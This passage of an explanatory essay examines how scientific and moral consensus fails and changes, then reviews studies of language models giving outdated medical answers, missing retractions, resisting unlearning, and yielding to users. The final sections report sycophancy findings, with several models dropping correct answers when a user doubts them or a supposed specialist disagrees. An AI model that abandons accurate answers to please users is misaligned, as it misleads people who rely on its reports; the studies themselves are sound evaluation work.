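| Excess acid causes most ulcers (1980) | Little warning: specialists broadly agreed | Little warning: several kinds of evidence implicated acid | Partial warning: few microbiologists took part |
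| Fat of all kinds causes heart disease (1980) | Warning: a national expert board objected to the advice | Warning: no trial had tested a low-fat diet for the public | Partial warning: critics spoke, but officials overrode them |

The tests perform worst on ulcers. Operations and drugs that reduced acid both helped patients, so different kinds of evidence agreed. The evidence agreed because acid is involved, but it could not show whether something else had made the stomach lining vulnerable. Someone applying Miller's test in 1980 would have had to notice that nobody was looking for another cause, which is much harder than checking whether existing studies agree.

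For heredity, the share of experts who agreed would have falsely reassured a reader. The reader could have found the problem by following the citations from Punnett to East and from East to Goddard, which show that the three were not independent authorities. Vickers advises outsiders not to examine the evidence themselves, so his test would have caught this case only through its diversity requirement. Miller's test suits the case better, but applying it takes more work and knowledge, which Vickers wanted to spare outsiders.

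It is easy to design a test that catches known failures, but a useful test must also let most sound claims through, and these tests might not have done so. In 1970 many Soviet geologists still rejected plate tectonics, and geologists in most countries were nearly all men, so someone applying the tests strictly could have withheld trust from the theory, which has since held up very well.

Suppose that experts agree on 100 claims, 10 of which will fail, and that a test flags 8 of those 10 along with 45 of the 90 that will last. Of the 53 flagged claims, 8 will fail, or about 15%. Of the 47 others, 2 will fail, or about 4%. Such a test is useful, but most of its warnings are false alarms. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because nobody has applied the tests to a representative set of claims that lasted.

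Vickers claims only that ideas which pass his test will last. Those that fail may last too, so he can fairly reply that he never meant the test as a warning. This makes his position easier to defend, but it leaves the test with no guidance on the many claims that fail it, including most medical and dietary advice.

### Can anyone check the criteria?

Vickers's statement that no qualifying claim has ever been overturned depends on knowing how many scientists agreed with each claim in the past. Historians almost never have such figures. They infer opinion from textbooks, conferences and letters, and people do not always say publicly what they think. Vickers and colleagues mention the American geologist Arthur Mirsky, who admitted deliberately sounding more opposed to continental drift than he was. If many geologists did the same, the published record makes the agreement against drift look stronger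 than it was. Others may have hidden their doubts about views that later proved right.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. When Vickers chose his conditions, he already knew which claims had failed, and the conditions are loose enough that he can exclude awkward cases. In his book he considers nineteenth-century physicists, who were confident about several things that later proved wrong. He answers that their community was not diverse, since about 99% of the relevant scientists were men, though he concedes that this may look like an easy way out. The answer also undermines one of his own examples, because the chemists who first agreed on the structure of benzene were nearly all men too. If their agreement did not meet his conditions, the early acceptance of the benzene ring can't count as a success for his test.

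A strict requirement of diversity also shortens the track record. Few scientific communities were both international and socially diverse before the late twentieth century, so most claims that meet the full test have had only a few decades in which to fail. Even a perfect record over so short a period is limited evidence. If n independent claims have passed the test and none has failed, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 claims and 0.3% for 1,000. Vickers doesn't rely on such a count, and the claims would not be independent, because many rest on the same methods.

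The result also depends on who counts as a relevant scientist. Vickers and colleagues note that anyone who wanted near-total agreement on human-caused climate change could ask only the scientists who wrote the United Nations climate panel's reports. People who want to show dissent widen the definition instead. The Discovery Institute, which campaigns against the theory of evolution, has gathered more than 1,000 signatures from "scientists", including mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. The world has at least 10 million scientists by that definition, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement.

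Neither a narrow nor a broad definition of the expert group is always right. A narrow group knows the evidence best, but its members may have trained together, and their careers may depend on the claim. American psychoanalysts in 1965 were such a group, and a survey that included research psychologists might have found more doubt. A broad group is harder to accuse of bias, but many of its members will repeat what the specialists told them, so their agreement adds little.

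### Measuring agreement directly

Vickers and colleagues ran the COVID-19 survey in June and July 2023 to measure scientific opinion instead of guessing at it. Each scientist was sent a short email by a colleague at their own institution, with a link to a single statement that took about ten seconds to answer. About 34% of the scientists replied, compared with 25% in the leading survey of climate scientists and 7% in a recent survey on research integrity.

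For COVID-19, it hardly mattered which scientists the team asked. Among physicists, 93.5% agreed that a virus causes the disease, compared with 93.2% of all the scientists surveyed. The choice of scientists may matter more for less famous questions, on which physicists would have no reason to hold an opinion.

Scientists who replied early were more likely to agree. Halfway through, after 4,505 answers, agreement stood at 95.2%. The team then sent a reminder, and the final figure of 93.2% implies that only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. If the scientists who never replied resembled the late ones, which is a guess, agreement among everyone invited would have been about 91%. Whether agreement reaches a 95% threshold can therefore depend on when the survey closes.

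The final figure was also below Vickers's own 95% threshold, although the cause of COVID-19 is about as well established as anything in medicine. Vickers and colleagues point out that the percentage depends on scoring choices. One can include or ignore neutral answers, and count "strongly agree" once or twice, which produces four different percentages from the same data. They advise treating the COVID-19 result as a baseline, which is sensible for surveys but makes the 95% in Vickers's test hard to take literally. The baseline is also useful only because everyone already knew that the claim was true.

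A percentage also can't show what the agreement is based on. In February 2024 Vickers and others used the same method to ask astrobiologists whether extraterrestrial life, at least of a basic kind, is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. About 86.5% agreed, only 7 points below the figure for COVID-19, although nobody has detected such life. The astrobiologists were agreeing only that it is likely. But someone who saw just the percentages could not tell that the COVID-19 claim rests on direct observation of a virus, while the astrobiologists' claim rests on an inference from the number of planets. This is why the condition that agreement be "born of scientific labour" matters so much, and a ten-second survey can't establish whether it is met.

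Repeated surveys could eventually deal with the problem of hindsight. If researchers record today what share of scientists regard each of several hundred claims as fact, people in fifty years can count how many claims above and below 95% agreement have failed, and nobody will be able to adjust the definitions to suit the outcome. The survey network has grown from 30 institutions to 80, with about 50,000 scientists, but Linköping University (2025) reported that the network's organisers were still looking for money to make it permanent.

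## Are moral reversals the same kind of thing as scientific ones?

In fifty years, people will be able to see which of today's moral views and scientific claims their society has dropped, but they will have no instrument to test whether it was right to drop the moral views.

It is also harder to say whose agreement counts. Moral philosophers are the obvious experts, but they disagree about many moral questions. A moral view therefore counts as settled here when nearly everyone in a society treats it as needing no argument.

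### Slavery and marriage

Three hundred years ago people across the world considered slavery legal and moral, according to The University Record, though enslaved people presumably disagreed. The Open University traces calls for abolition to the French jurist Jean Bodin in the 1570s, but philosophers mostly took slavery for granted until Quakers such as John Woolman attacked it in the eighteenth century. From the late 1780s British campaigners organised petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. As HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts, a conservative reaction to the French Revolution stalled the campaign for a time, but Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Some people still keep slaves illegally, but hardly anyone defends slavery in public.

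Americans changed their minds about marriage between Black and white people later, and almost as completely. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) puts approval at 4% in 1958 and 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. Approval jumped from 48% to 64% in 1997, passed 70% in 2003 and reached 94% in 2021. Deaths among older people cannot explain all of the change. In 2021, 91% of people aged 50 or over approved. They had been about 20 or older in 1991, when approval was only 64% even among the under-30s, the most approving age group. Many of them must therefore have changed their minds, or at least what they told pollsters.

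Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage in 1996, 23 years after American psychiatrists stopped classing homosexuality as a disorder. Gallup (2026) reports support of 27% in that first poll, 42% in May 2004, 40% in 2009 and 53% in May 2011. Support reached 60% in May 2015, just before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. It peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 69%, 68% and 65% in the next three polls.

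| | Marriage between Black and white people | Same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|
| First poll | 4% (1958) | 27% (1996) |
| Year after nationwide legalisation | 20% (1968) | 61% (2016) |
| First majority | 64% (1997) | 53% (2011) |
| 14 or 15 years after the first majority | 86% (2011) | 65% (2026) |
| Highest reading | 94% (2021) | 71% (2022 and 2023) |

The 86% comes from Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*. The two questions differ slightly, since one is about whether people approve of the marriages and the other is about whether the law should recognise them.

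Small changes in these polls are weak evidence that opinion has changed. In July 2004 Gallup asked about same-sex marriage without first asking about gay rights, and support was 32%, ten points lower than in May. The recent polls use the same wording and question order, but each has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two of them is nearly 6 points. The national fall from 71% to 65% only just exceeds that margin.

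The drop in Republican support for same-sex marriage is much too large to be chance. In Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), it falls from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats' support stays at 87% and independents' drops six points to 67%. The gap between the parties has grown from 32 points to 50. Some of the Republican drop could come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party, but that would not lower the national figure.

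Someone who extended the trend from 1996 to 2022 would have predicted about 78% support for same-sex marriage by 2026. They would have mistaken a large and growing majority for a settled view, although more than a quarter of Americans still disagreed. FOX 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* overstates the reversal, since support was lower in 2019. Americans are arguing about same-sex marriage again, but the law has not changed, and the site also reports that the Supreme Court has rejected a call to overturn its ruling.

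### Discovery, correction or a change of attitude?

Moral realists hold that there are facts about right and wrong, and that people can be mistaken about them, as biologists once were about the number of human chromosomes. If so, the defenders of slavery made an error that the abolitionists corrected. Past reversals are then evidence that today's moral consensus could also be wrong, because they show that whole societies can be sincerely and confidently mistaken.

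A moral realist has to use present moral views to decide which past ones were errors. A slaveholder could have used his own views to call abolition the mistake. Geologists who doubted sea-floor spreading could check magnetic readings that didn't depend on whether they believed the theory, but the slaveholder had no comparable evidence.

The history of abolition raises another difficulty. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Hardy and Weinberg did in genetics. Slaves and other critics attacked slavery in many civilisations, but a lasting campaign against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's work. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown links the campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. This is good evidence that abolition was not inevitable, but weaker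 evidence that there was no moral truth to discover, because Brown also thinks that economic interests helped make such movements rare, and those interests could have suppressed a true view as easily as a false one.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks for a way to recognise moral progress without assuming that present views are right. She suggests examining how a society changed its mind. If people reached the new view by reducing their biases, or by living under a new arrangement and learning from the results, they have some reason to trust it.

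Anderson explains the method in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than free workers in the North. They had an obvious interest in believing this, and further argument did little to change their minds. But slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not move south to be enslaved. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed slavery, was also biased. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but his plan for abolition would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades, partly to protect their owners' fortunes.

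Anderson compares techniques for correcting such biases to blinded medical trials. These techniques make conclusions more reliable, but she says, "It doesn't mean that they're necessarily true." People can also disagree about which influences count as biases. A slaveholder might have called the abolitionists' sympathy a bias. Her method works best when the people affected can object and others can observe what they do, as with the slaves who escaped.

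Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are mainly interested in why people extend moral concern to outsiders. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they argue that human beings have evolved to be more exclusive when they grow up with signs that outsiders are a threat. In a review of their 2018 book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard adds that the effect depends on how harsh people think conditions are, so a demagogue can make them less inclusive by frightening them.

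Their theory allows for moral questions to reopen, as same-sex marriage has. But Gallup's polls do not test the theory, because they did not measure whether Republicans had come to feel more threatened. Gibbard finds the general thesis plausible but asks what makes people improve their norms when they examine them, rather than make them worse.

Other philosophers deny that there are moral facts. On the simplest version of this view, "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval, roughly "Stealing: Boo!" If so, a society that turns against slavery changes its attitude without correcting a mistake, and past moral changes are no more evidence of present moral error than past changes in fashion are. Quasi-realists agree that there are no independent moral facts, but they try to justify ordinary talk of moral truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* explains.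 The quasi-realist Simon Blackburn treats the worry that one might be wrong as a worry that one's view would not survive better information or clearer thinking. The history of slavery can support that worry, because many people's views did not survive.

Moral disputes include factual claims, which can be false whatever one thinks about moral facts. Examples are the claim that slaves were better off than free workers and Goddard's claims about "feeblemindedness". To that extent, moral and scientific reversals are the same kind of thing, but a moral dispute can continue after everyone agrees on the facts. A person who knew exactly how slaves lived could still have said that their suffering did not matter, and no further observation would have proved him wrong.

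### Are we party to a moral catastrophe?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that present-day Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, and he has in mind wrongs with on the order of a million victims a year. His argument assumes moral realism.

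Williams first reasons by induction. Nearly every past society had horrific moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but they considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. We feel as sure of our values as they did of theirs, so we probably have blind spots too. Williams adds that a generation free of blind spots would probably come right after one with only a few, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

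Williams's argument resembles Laudan's pessimistic induction about science, and Williams admits that he is not a historian and is relying largely on his own impression of the past. But his argument needs a much weaker premise. Laudan's critics could answer that most successful theories might still be true. Williams needs only one grave mistake per society, not a high overall rate of error, because a society could be right about 198 of its 200 moral views and still keep slaves.

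If moral realism is true, our disagreement with past societies means that a whole society has been confidently wrong about something important. The mistake was theirs if we are right to condemn what they did, and it is ours if we are wrong. So we can use our values to condemn the past and still have reason to distrust those values.

A more promising argument is that modern democracies belong in a different reference class. If past societies went wrong mainly because they silenced the people they harmed, votes and a free press should make such mistakes rarer. They probably do, but democracies with both were still sterilising people under eugenic laws in the 1970s. Some possible victims, such as pigs and people not yet born, also cannot protest under any system. Anderson's method for correcting bias is weakest in these cases.

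Williams's other argument does not depend on history. He counts the ways in which a society could be catastrophically wrong. It could be wrong about who matters morally, what harms them, how severely to punish criminals, or how much it owes to poor people abroad. Suppose someone is 95% confident on each of 15 such questions that current practice is not catastrophic. If the questions are independent, the chance that all 15 practices are acceptable is

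0.95^15 ≈ 0.46.

That leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe, although the person is confident about every practice taken singly.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs, which Williams offers as an illustration. If the person is 99% confident on each question, the chance of a catastrophe drops to 14%. The answer also depends on whether the errors are independent. At 95% confidence, the chance is 5% if a single flaw in the person's moral thinking would make all 15 answers wrong, and 75% if no two of the catastrophes could occur together.

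Williams considers his 54% conservative, because a full list would be longer, some items deserve more than 5%, and some mistakes exclude each other. For example, a country cannot punish the same crimes both too harshly and too leniently. On moral standing, he finds a possible catastrophe whichever answer is right. If human fetuses have a full right to life, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year. If consciousness is what matters and a pig has a hundredth as much as a person, killing 100 million pigs a year is comparably bad. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, society may be wrongly pressing a million women a year to accept life-changing burdens.

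Adding items to the list raises the total only if each has a real chance of being a grave mistake. Williams also includes divorce, which would be catastrophic if breaking a solemn promise were about as serious as harming someone. Few people would give that a 5% chance. The argument therefore shows that modest doubts can add up to a large one, but its 54% estimate is unreliable. The historical argument better supports the view that some grave mistake is likely, though it provides no figure.

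### Can we tell which practices people will condemn?

*What will future generations condemn us for?* (Green, 2010) quotes a Washington Post article in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. The first is that people have already heard the arguments against it. The second is that its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral case. The third is that its supporters avoid learning things that would trouble them, as people who ate sugar avoided thinking about the slaves who grew it. Appiah's candidates were prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and damage to the environment.

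The signs fit slavery less well than he suggests. Slaveholders argued that growing cotton required slaves, but they also defended slavery on moral grounds at great length, and preachers praised it in their sermons. Someone looking for the second sign in the American South of the 1850s could easily have decided that slavery passed the test.

People also read their existing beliefs into the signs. An article in Crisis Magazine, a Catholic publication, argued that abortion fits Appiah's signs perfectly and objected that he had left it out. First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* hints at a similar omission. A supporter of abortion rights would answer that the second sign is missing, because her side has a moral argument about women's control of their own bodies. To settle whether that argument is good enough, the two sides would have to return to the dispute that the signs were supposed to help with.

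The signs can also produce false alarms. GOOD, discussing Appiah's list, warns that it can be hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like prohibition while it is happening. Campaigners against alcohol had familiar arguments and mass support, and many drinkers probably preferred not to think about the damage. Americans banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Anderson could reasonably count this as an experiment that taught people something, but they learned it only by living under the ban.

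Even a correct prediction that people will condemn a practice would not show that the practice is wrong. If cheap substitutes replace meat, people may come to condemn slaughterhouses partly because they no longer need them. That would make it easier to see a wrong that had been there all along, but also to condemn slaughterhouses even if they were not wrong, because doing so would require no sacrifice.

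### What to do about an unidentified mistake

Even if Williams is right that some present view is probably mistaken, we can't tell from his argument which one it is. Similarly, we can't work out which textbook claim to reject just from knowing that textbooks contain errors. His argument therefore gives no special support to vegetarians, opponents of abortion or anyone else who thinks they know which view is wrong.

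A society also cannot avoid moral mistakes just by playing safe. A person who is unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them, but a country that is unsure about foreign wars may be wrong whether it fights or stays out. Guarding against one catastrophe also uses money and effort that could have gone into preventing another, and a society cannot guard against a problem that no one has thought of.

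Williams replies that ending any catastrophe would require people to recognise it and then be able to change course. Societies can prepare for both now by supporting research and open argument, saving resources, and keeping their laws easy to change. He gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent the Civil War. If enough states had ratified it, it would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have allowed for the chance that they were wrong.

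Williams goes further and says that halting the unknown catastrophe could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including more austere lives and less privacy. That conclusion depends on both a high probability of catastrophe and some knowledge of what speeds up moral progress. He leaves the second question to sociologists and concedes that the sacrifices might be wrong. Keeping inquiry open is much easier to justify. Even a modest chance of a grave mistake makes it worth protecting people's ability to find it, because the burden of doing so is small compared with the harm done by a mistake like slavery.

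A society can keep inquiry open and still make some laws hard to reverse. Williams is suspicious of writing any policy into a constitution, but the United States abolished slavery with the Thirteenth Amendment, and few people would want that to be easier to repeal. Anderson's account of bias helps to explain how it differs from the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slaveholders from the people with the strongest reason to object. The Thirteenth Amendment freed those people to take part in the argument.

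## How do language models handle consensus, and consensus that has changed?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text written over many decades, including views that experts have since abandoned and the views that replaced them. During training, a model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more likely. This is repeated across all the text, so a claim that appears in thousands of documents influences the model's answers more than a correction that appears in a few.

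Older claims tend to appear more often in training text because people have had longer to repeat them. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) checked this for medical reviews by counting how often their titles appear in the training text of the language model OLMo 2, which anyone can search. The titles of the oldest reviews generally appeared most often, and the counts fell almost steadily for more recent ones.

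The older view's head start probably matters less for famous reversals. People have written a lot about bacteria and ulcers since the 1990s, so a model has plenty of text from which to learn the correction. A model is less likely to learn a correction that few people discuss.

Language models can miss retractions, in which a journal withdraws an article. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly said that between 82% and 88% of the articles had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. A similar check of 34,070 sound articles produced only 28 false claims of retraction. But a program that always answered "not retracted" would have made no false claims, and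 would have done only somewhat worse on the retracted articles.

### Questions whose answers changed

Cochrane updates many of its medical reviews as new trials appear, and sometimes changes their conclusions. In 2011, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, Cochrane had concluded that they may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

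Vladika and colleagues used Cochrane reviews to test whether models give outdated answers. They collected the abstracts of reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini turn each into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions, about three-quarters of them from reviews that Cochrane never updated. The team found 512 questions on which the verdict had changed, checked them by hand, and named this subset MedChangeQA.

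Eight models answered the questions without access to sources. The team scored the answers to the changed questions twice, once against the previous verdict and once against the latest. The first three columns show F1 scores, which measure both how often a model is right when it gives a verdict and how many of the questions that deserve that verdict it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | All 16,501 questions | Changed questions, old verdicts | Changed questions, latest verdicts | Share of changed questions answered with the old verdict |
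|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models relied on outdated knowledge, but their figures don't support such a strong claim. Random guessing among the three verdicts would score about 33 on the changed questions, against either the old or the latest verdicts. Most of the models scored about the same, which suggests that they usually had no good answer, old or new. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave the old verdict more often than guessing would easily explain, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts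 better than the old ones.

The test may also penalise caution. In 237 of the 512 cases the old verdict was "not enough information", so a model that gave this answer because it was unsure would often look outdated. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer, which is not a reversal because nobody had settled the question before.

The models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, which is a stronger sign that older text influences their answers. Their training text ran until 2023, so the questions were not simply too new. But the scores may also be lower because recent reviews ask about narrower or less familiar treatments. All eight models date from 2023 to early 2025, and several are small.

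In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reject bad advice. They took 195 current recommendations, mostly from guidelines on HIV and diabetes, and wrote an "outdated" version of each that contradicted it. They built 4,290 patient scenarios around the pairs and asked seven models whether the advice was right.

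GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the outdated advice only 39.5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 27.8%. A model that approved everything would score 100% and 0%, averaging 50%. The best average in the study was GPT-4o's 65%. The much smaller Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the outdated advice, so larger models were not reliably better at rejecting it.

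The researchers wrote the outdated advice themselves, so the models may never have seen it in training. The results are good evidence that these models approved plausible medical advice too readily, but they cannot show that old guidelines misled the models.

### Does giving a model the new advice fix the problem?

The obvious remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval made models more likely to endorse current advice but sometimes worse at rejecting the outdated version. Their conflict ratio rises when a model endorses two contradictory recommendations. Retrieval raised it from 0.45 to 0.70 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.34 to 0.40 for Ministral-8B.

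They also tried further training that rewarded models for preferring the current advice to the outdated version. For Llama-3-8B, this training alone barely helped, reducing the ratio to 0.43, but combining it with retrieval reduced the ratio to 0.26. The combination reduced Ministral-8B's ratio to 0.10. The conditions were favourable because the collection the software searched contained the exact recommendations in the test. A hospital would have to find the right passage among many guidelines, some outdated.

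The results of further training can also depend on how the new facts are presented. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) updated a small model, Qwen3-4B, with recent cancer guidelines and tested it on 1,992 cases in which it had to work out a cancer's stage, or roughly how far it had spread. Without this training, the model got 57.6% right. Training on exercises that matched several similar patients to a shared list of answers raised this to 64.8%, while three other formats with the same content reached between 61.5% and 62.7%. Two retrieval methods reached about 60%, and both lowered the model's score on a separate test of conversations with doctors.

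For comparison, Huang and colleagues gave the staging cases to three of the strongest models of early 2026, without any special training. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. Some of their mistakes may have come from difficult cases rather than outdated knowledge, since the best of these models beat the untrained small model by less than ten points.

There is a more direct hint in the same study's results on an older test. Guidelines on the most common type of lung cancer have changed so much that the test's answer key is now largely out of date, so a model that follows current advice should lose marks. The small model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after the best update training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%, so they were apparently still giving many of the older answers, though they may also have seen the test in training. Either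 way, a developer who relied on this test would have rewarded outdated answers.

The best test of recent models, *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), gives them the new advice directly. It covers 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. For each change, it gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current advice. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important about the new recommendation.

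| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, almost always detected that the advice had changed. But more than a fifth of its answers left out or altered an important detail, such as which patients the advice covered or how strongly the guideline recommended a treatment. About 8% of its answers were clinically wrong even though it was given the new evidence.

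Few of these failures seem to come from repeating the old view. Qwen3-4B, which the team studied most closely, did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the changes, but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Outdated content was most common when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%), and least common when the guideline had added something new (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but made no clear difference to how often it got the whole change right.

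Two clinicians also reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample the team had chosen to include more failures than usual. Of the 144 they judged incomplete, 61 were clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out without making the advice wrong, so the share of incomplete answers overstates the danger to patients.

### Can developers remove a retracted claim?

Developers might prefer to remove a discredited claim from a model altogether. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried this with unlearning methods, which train a model to stop giving particular answers. One of their three datasets contains 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim and divided the questions into two sets. If unlearning on the first set had removed a claim from the model, the model should have failed the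 second set too.

One method cut OLMo-3-7B's exact answers on the first set from 87.9% to 44.6%, but on the reworded questions only from 84.6% to 78.5%. The model had mostly stopped answering particular questions and could still produce the claim when asked differently.

A second method worked much better on Llama-3-8B. Exact answers fell from 84.6% to 33.1% on the training questions and from 76.2% to 12.8% on the reworded ones. But the model lost a good deal of unrelated knowledge along with the claims. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, fell from 64.8% to 51.1%.

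Both models are small, and unlearning might work better on larger ones. Even perfect unlearning would solve only part of the problem. A reader who asks about a retracted paper needs to know that the journal withdrew it, and a model that has unlearned the paper's claims may be less able to explain what was wrong with them. Likewise, a model could hardly explain why biologists once counted 48 human chromosomes if its developers had removed every trace of the mistake.

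### Do models give way to sceptical users?

A model can learn the current consensus and still abandon it when a user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On scientific questions, it could produce false balance, where a model presents two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) with questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon collected 135,000 answers and measured how often they used wording that asserted the consensus, hedged, or treated the matter as an open debate.

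The models did not generally back away from the consensus when users doubted it. On climate change, Llama's rate of assertive wording nearly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen became somewhat more assertive but softened its tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, so Cheon also had another model compare pairs of Llama's answers. That model rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of the pairs.

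Mistral may have answered consistently partly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubts, so its consistency may not show resistance to pressure. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The best classifiers were always right for Llama and Qwen but only 72% right for Mistral, when guessing would have given 50%.

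There were important exceptions. Llama rebutted vaccine myths less firmly when sceptical users repeated them than when neutral users did. When users became more sceptical over a five-turn conversation about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly, and Qwen became less firm overall. A test with only one question per conversation would not have shown these changes.

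These are also three of the best-known subjects of public scientific dispute, and the models' training data probably included many rebuttals of the same myths. The models' firmness on climate change is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to doubts about a little-known medical guideline. Much stronger models now exist and may behave differently.

### Do they give way to experts?

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested a more specific kind of pressure and included newer models. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and law, each with a passage containing the evidence. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and in some cases they described that assistant as specialised in the field. In the main experiment the other assistant gave no reasons, so a model that changed its answer had no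 new information about the question itself.

All five models in the main experiment became less accurate after the "specialist" disagreed, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers, compared with 10.0% when the other assistant was anonymous. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most accuracy, mainly because of the disagreement itself rather than the expert label. It abandoned 23.3% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 22.0% when the anonymous assistant did.

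Changing an answer after disagreement can be sensible, because some first answers are wrong. But a model that is usually right has many more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, revising them improves accuracy only when

(share of wrong answers changed) / (share of correct answers changed) > a/(1 − a).

At 90% accuracy, the model must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one.

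Tang and Lin also tested four models from 2026 on a smaller set of 250 questions, although not every model gave a usable answer to every question. The table shows how many answers changed after the specialist disagreed.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 28 | 6 | −8.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 16 | 4 | −4.8 |
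| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 9 | 3 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 4 | +0.4 |

GPT-5.6-terra began with 223 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, so to keep its accuracy it needed to change wrong answers at about eight times the rate of correct ones. It changed 22% of the wrong answers and 13% of the correct ones, a ratio of less than two. Claude Opus 4.8 kept its accuracy mainly by hardly ever changing an answer, which would be a weakness if the critic were usually right.

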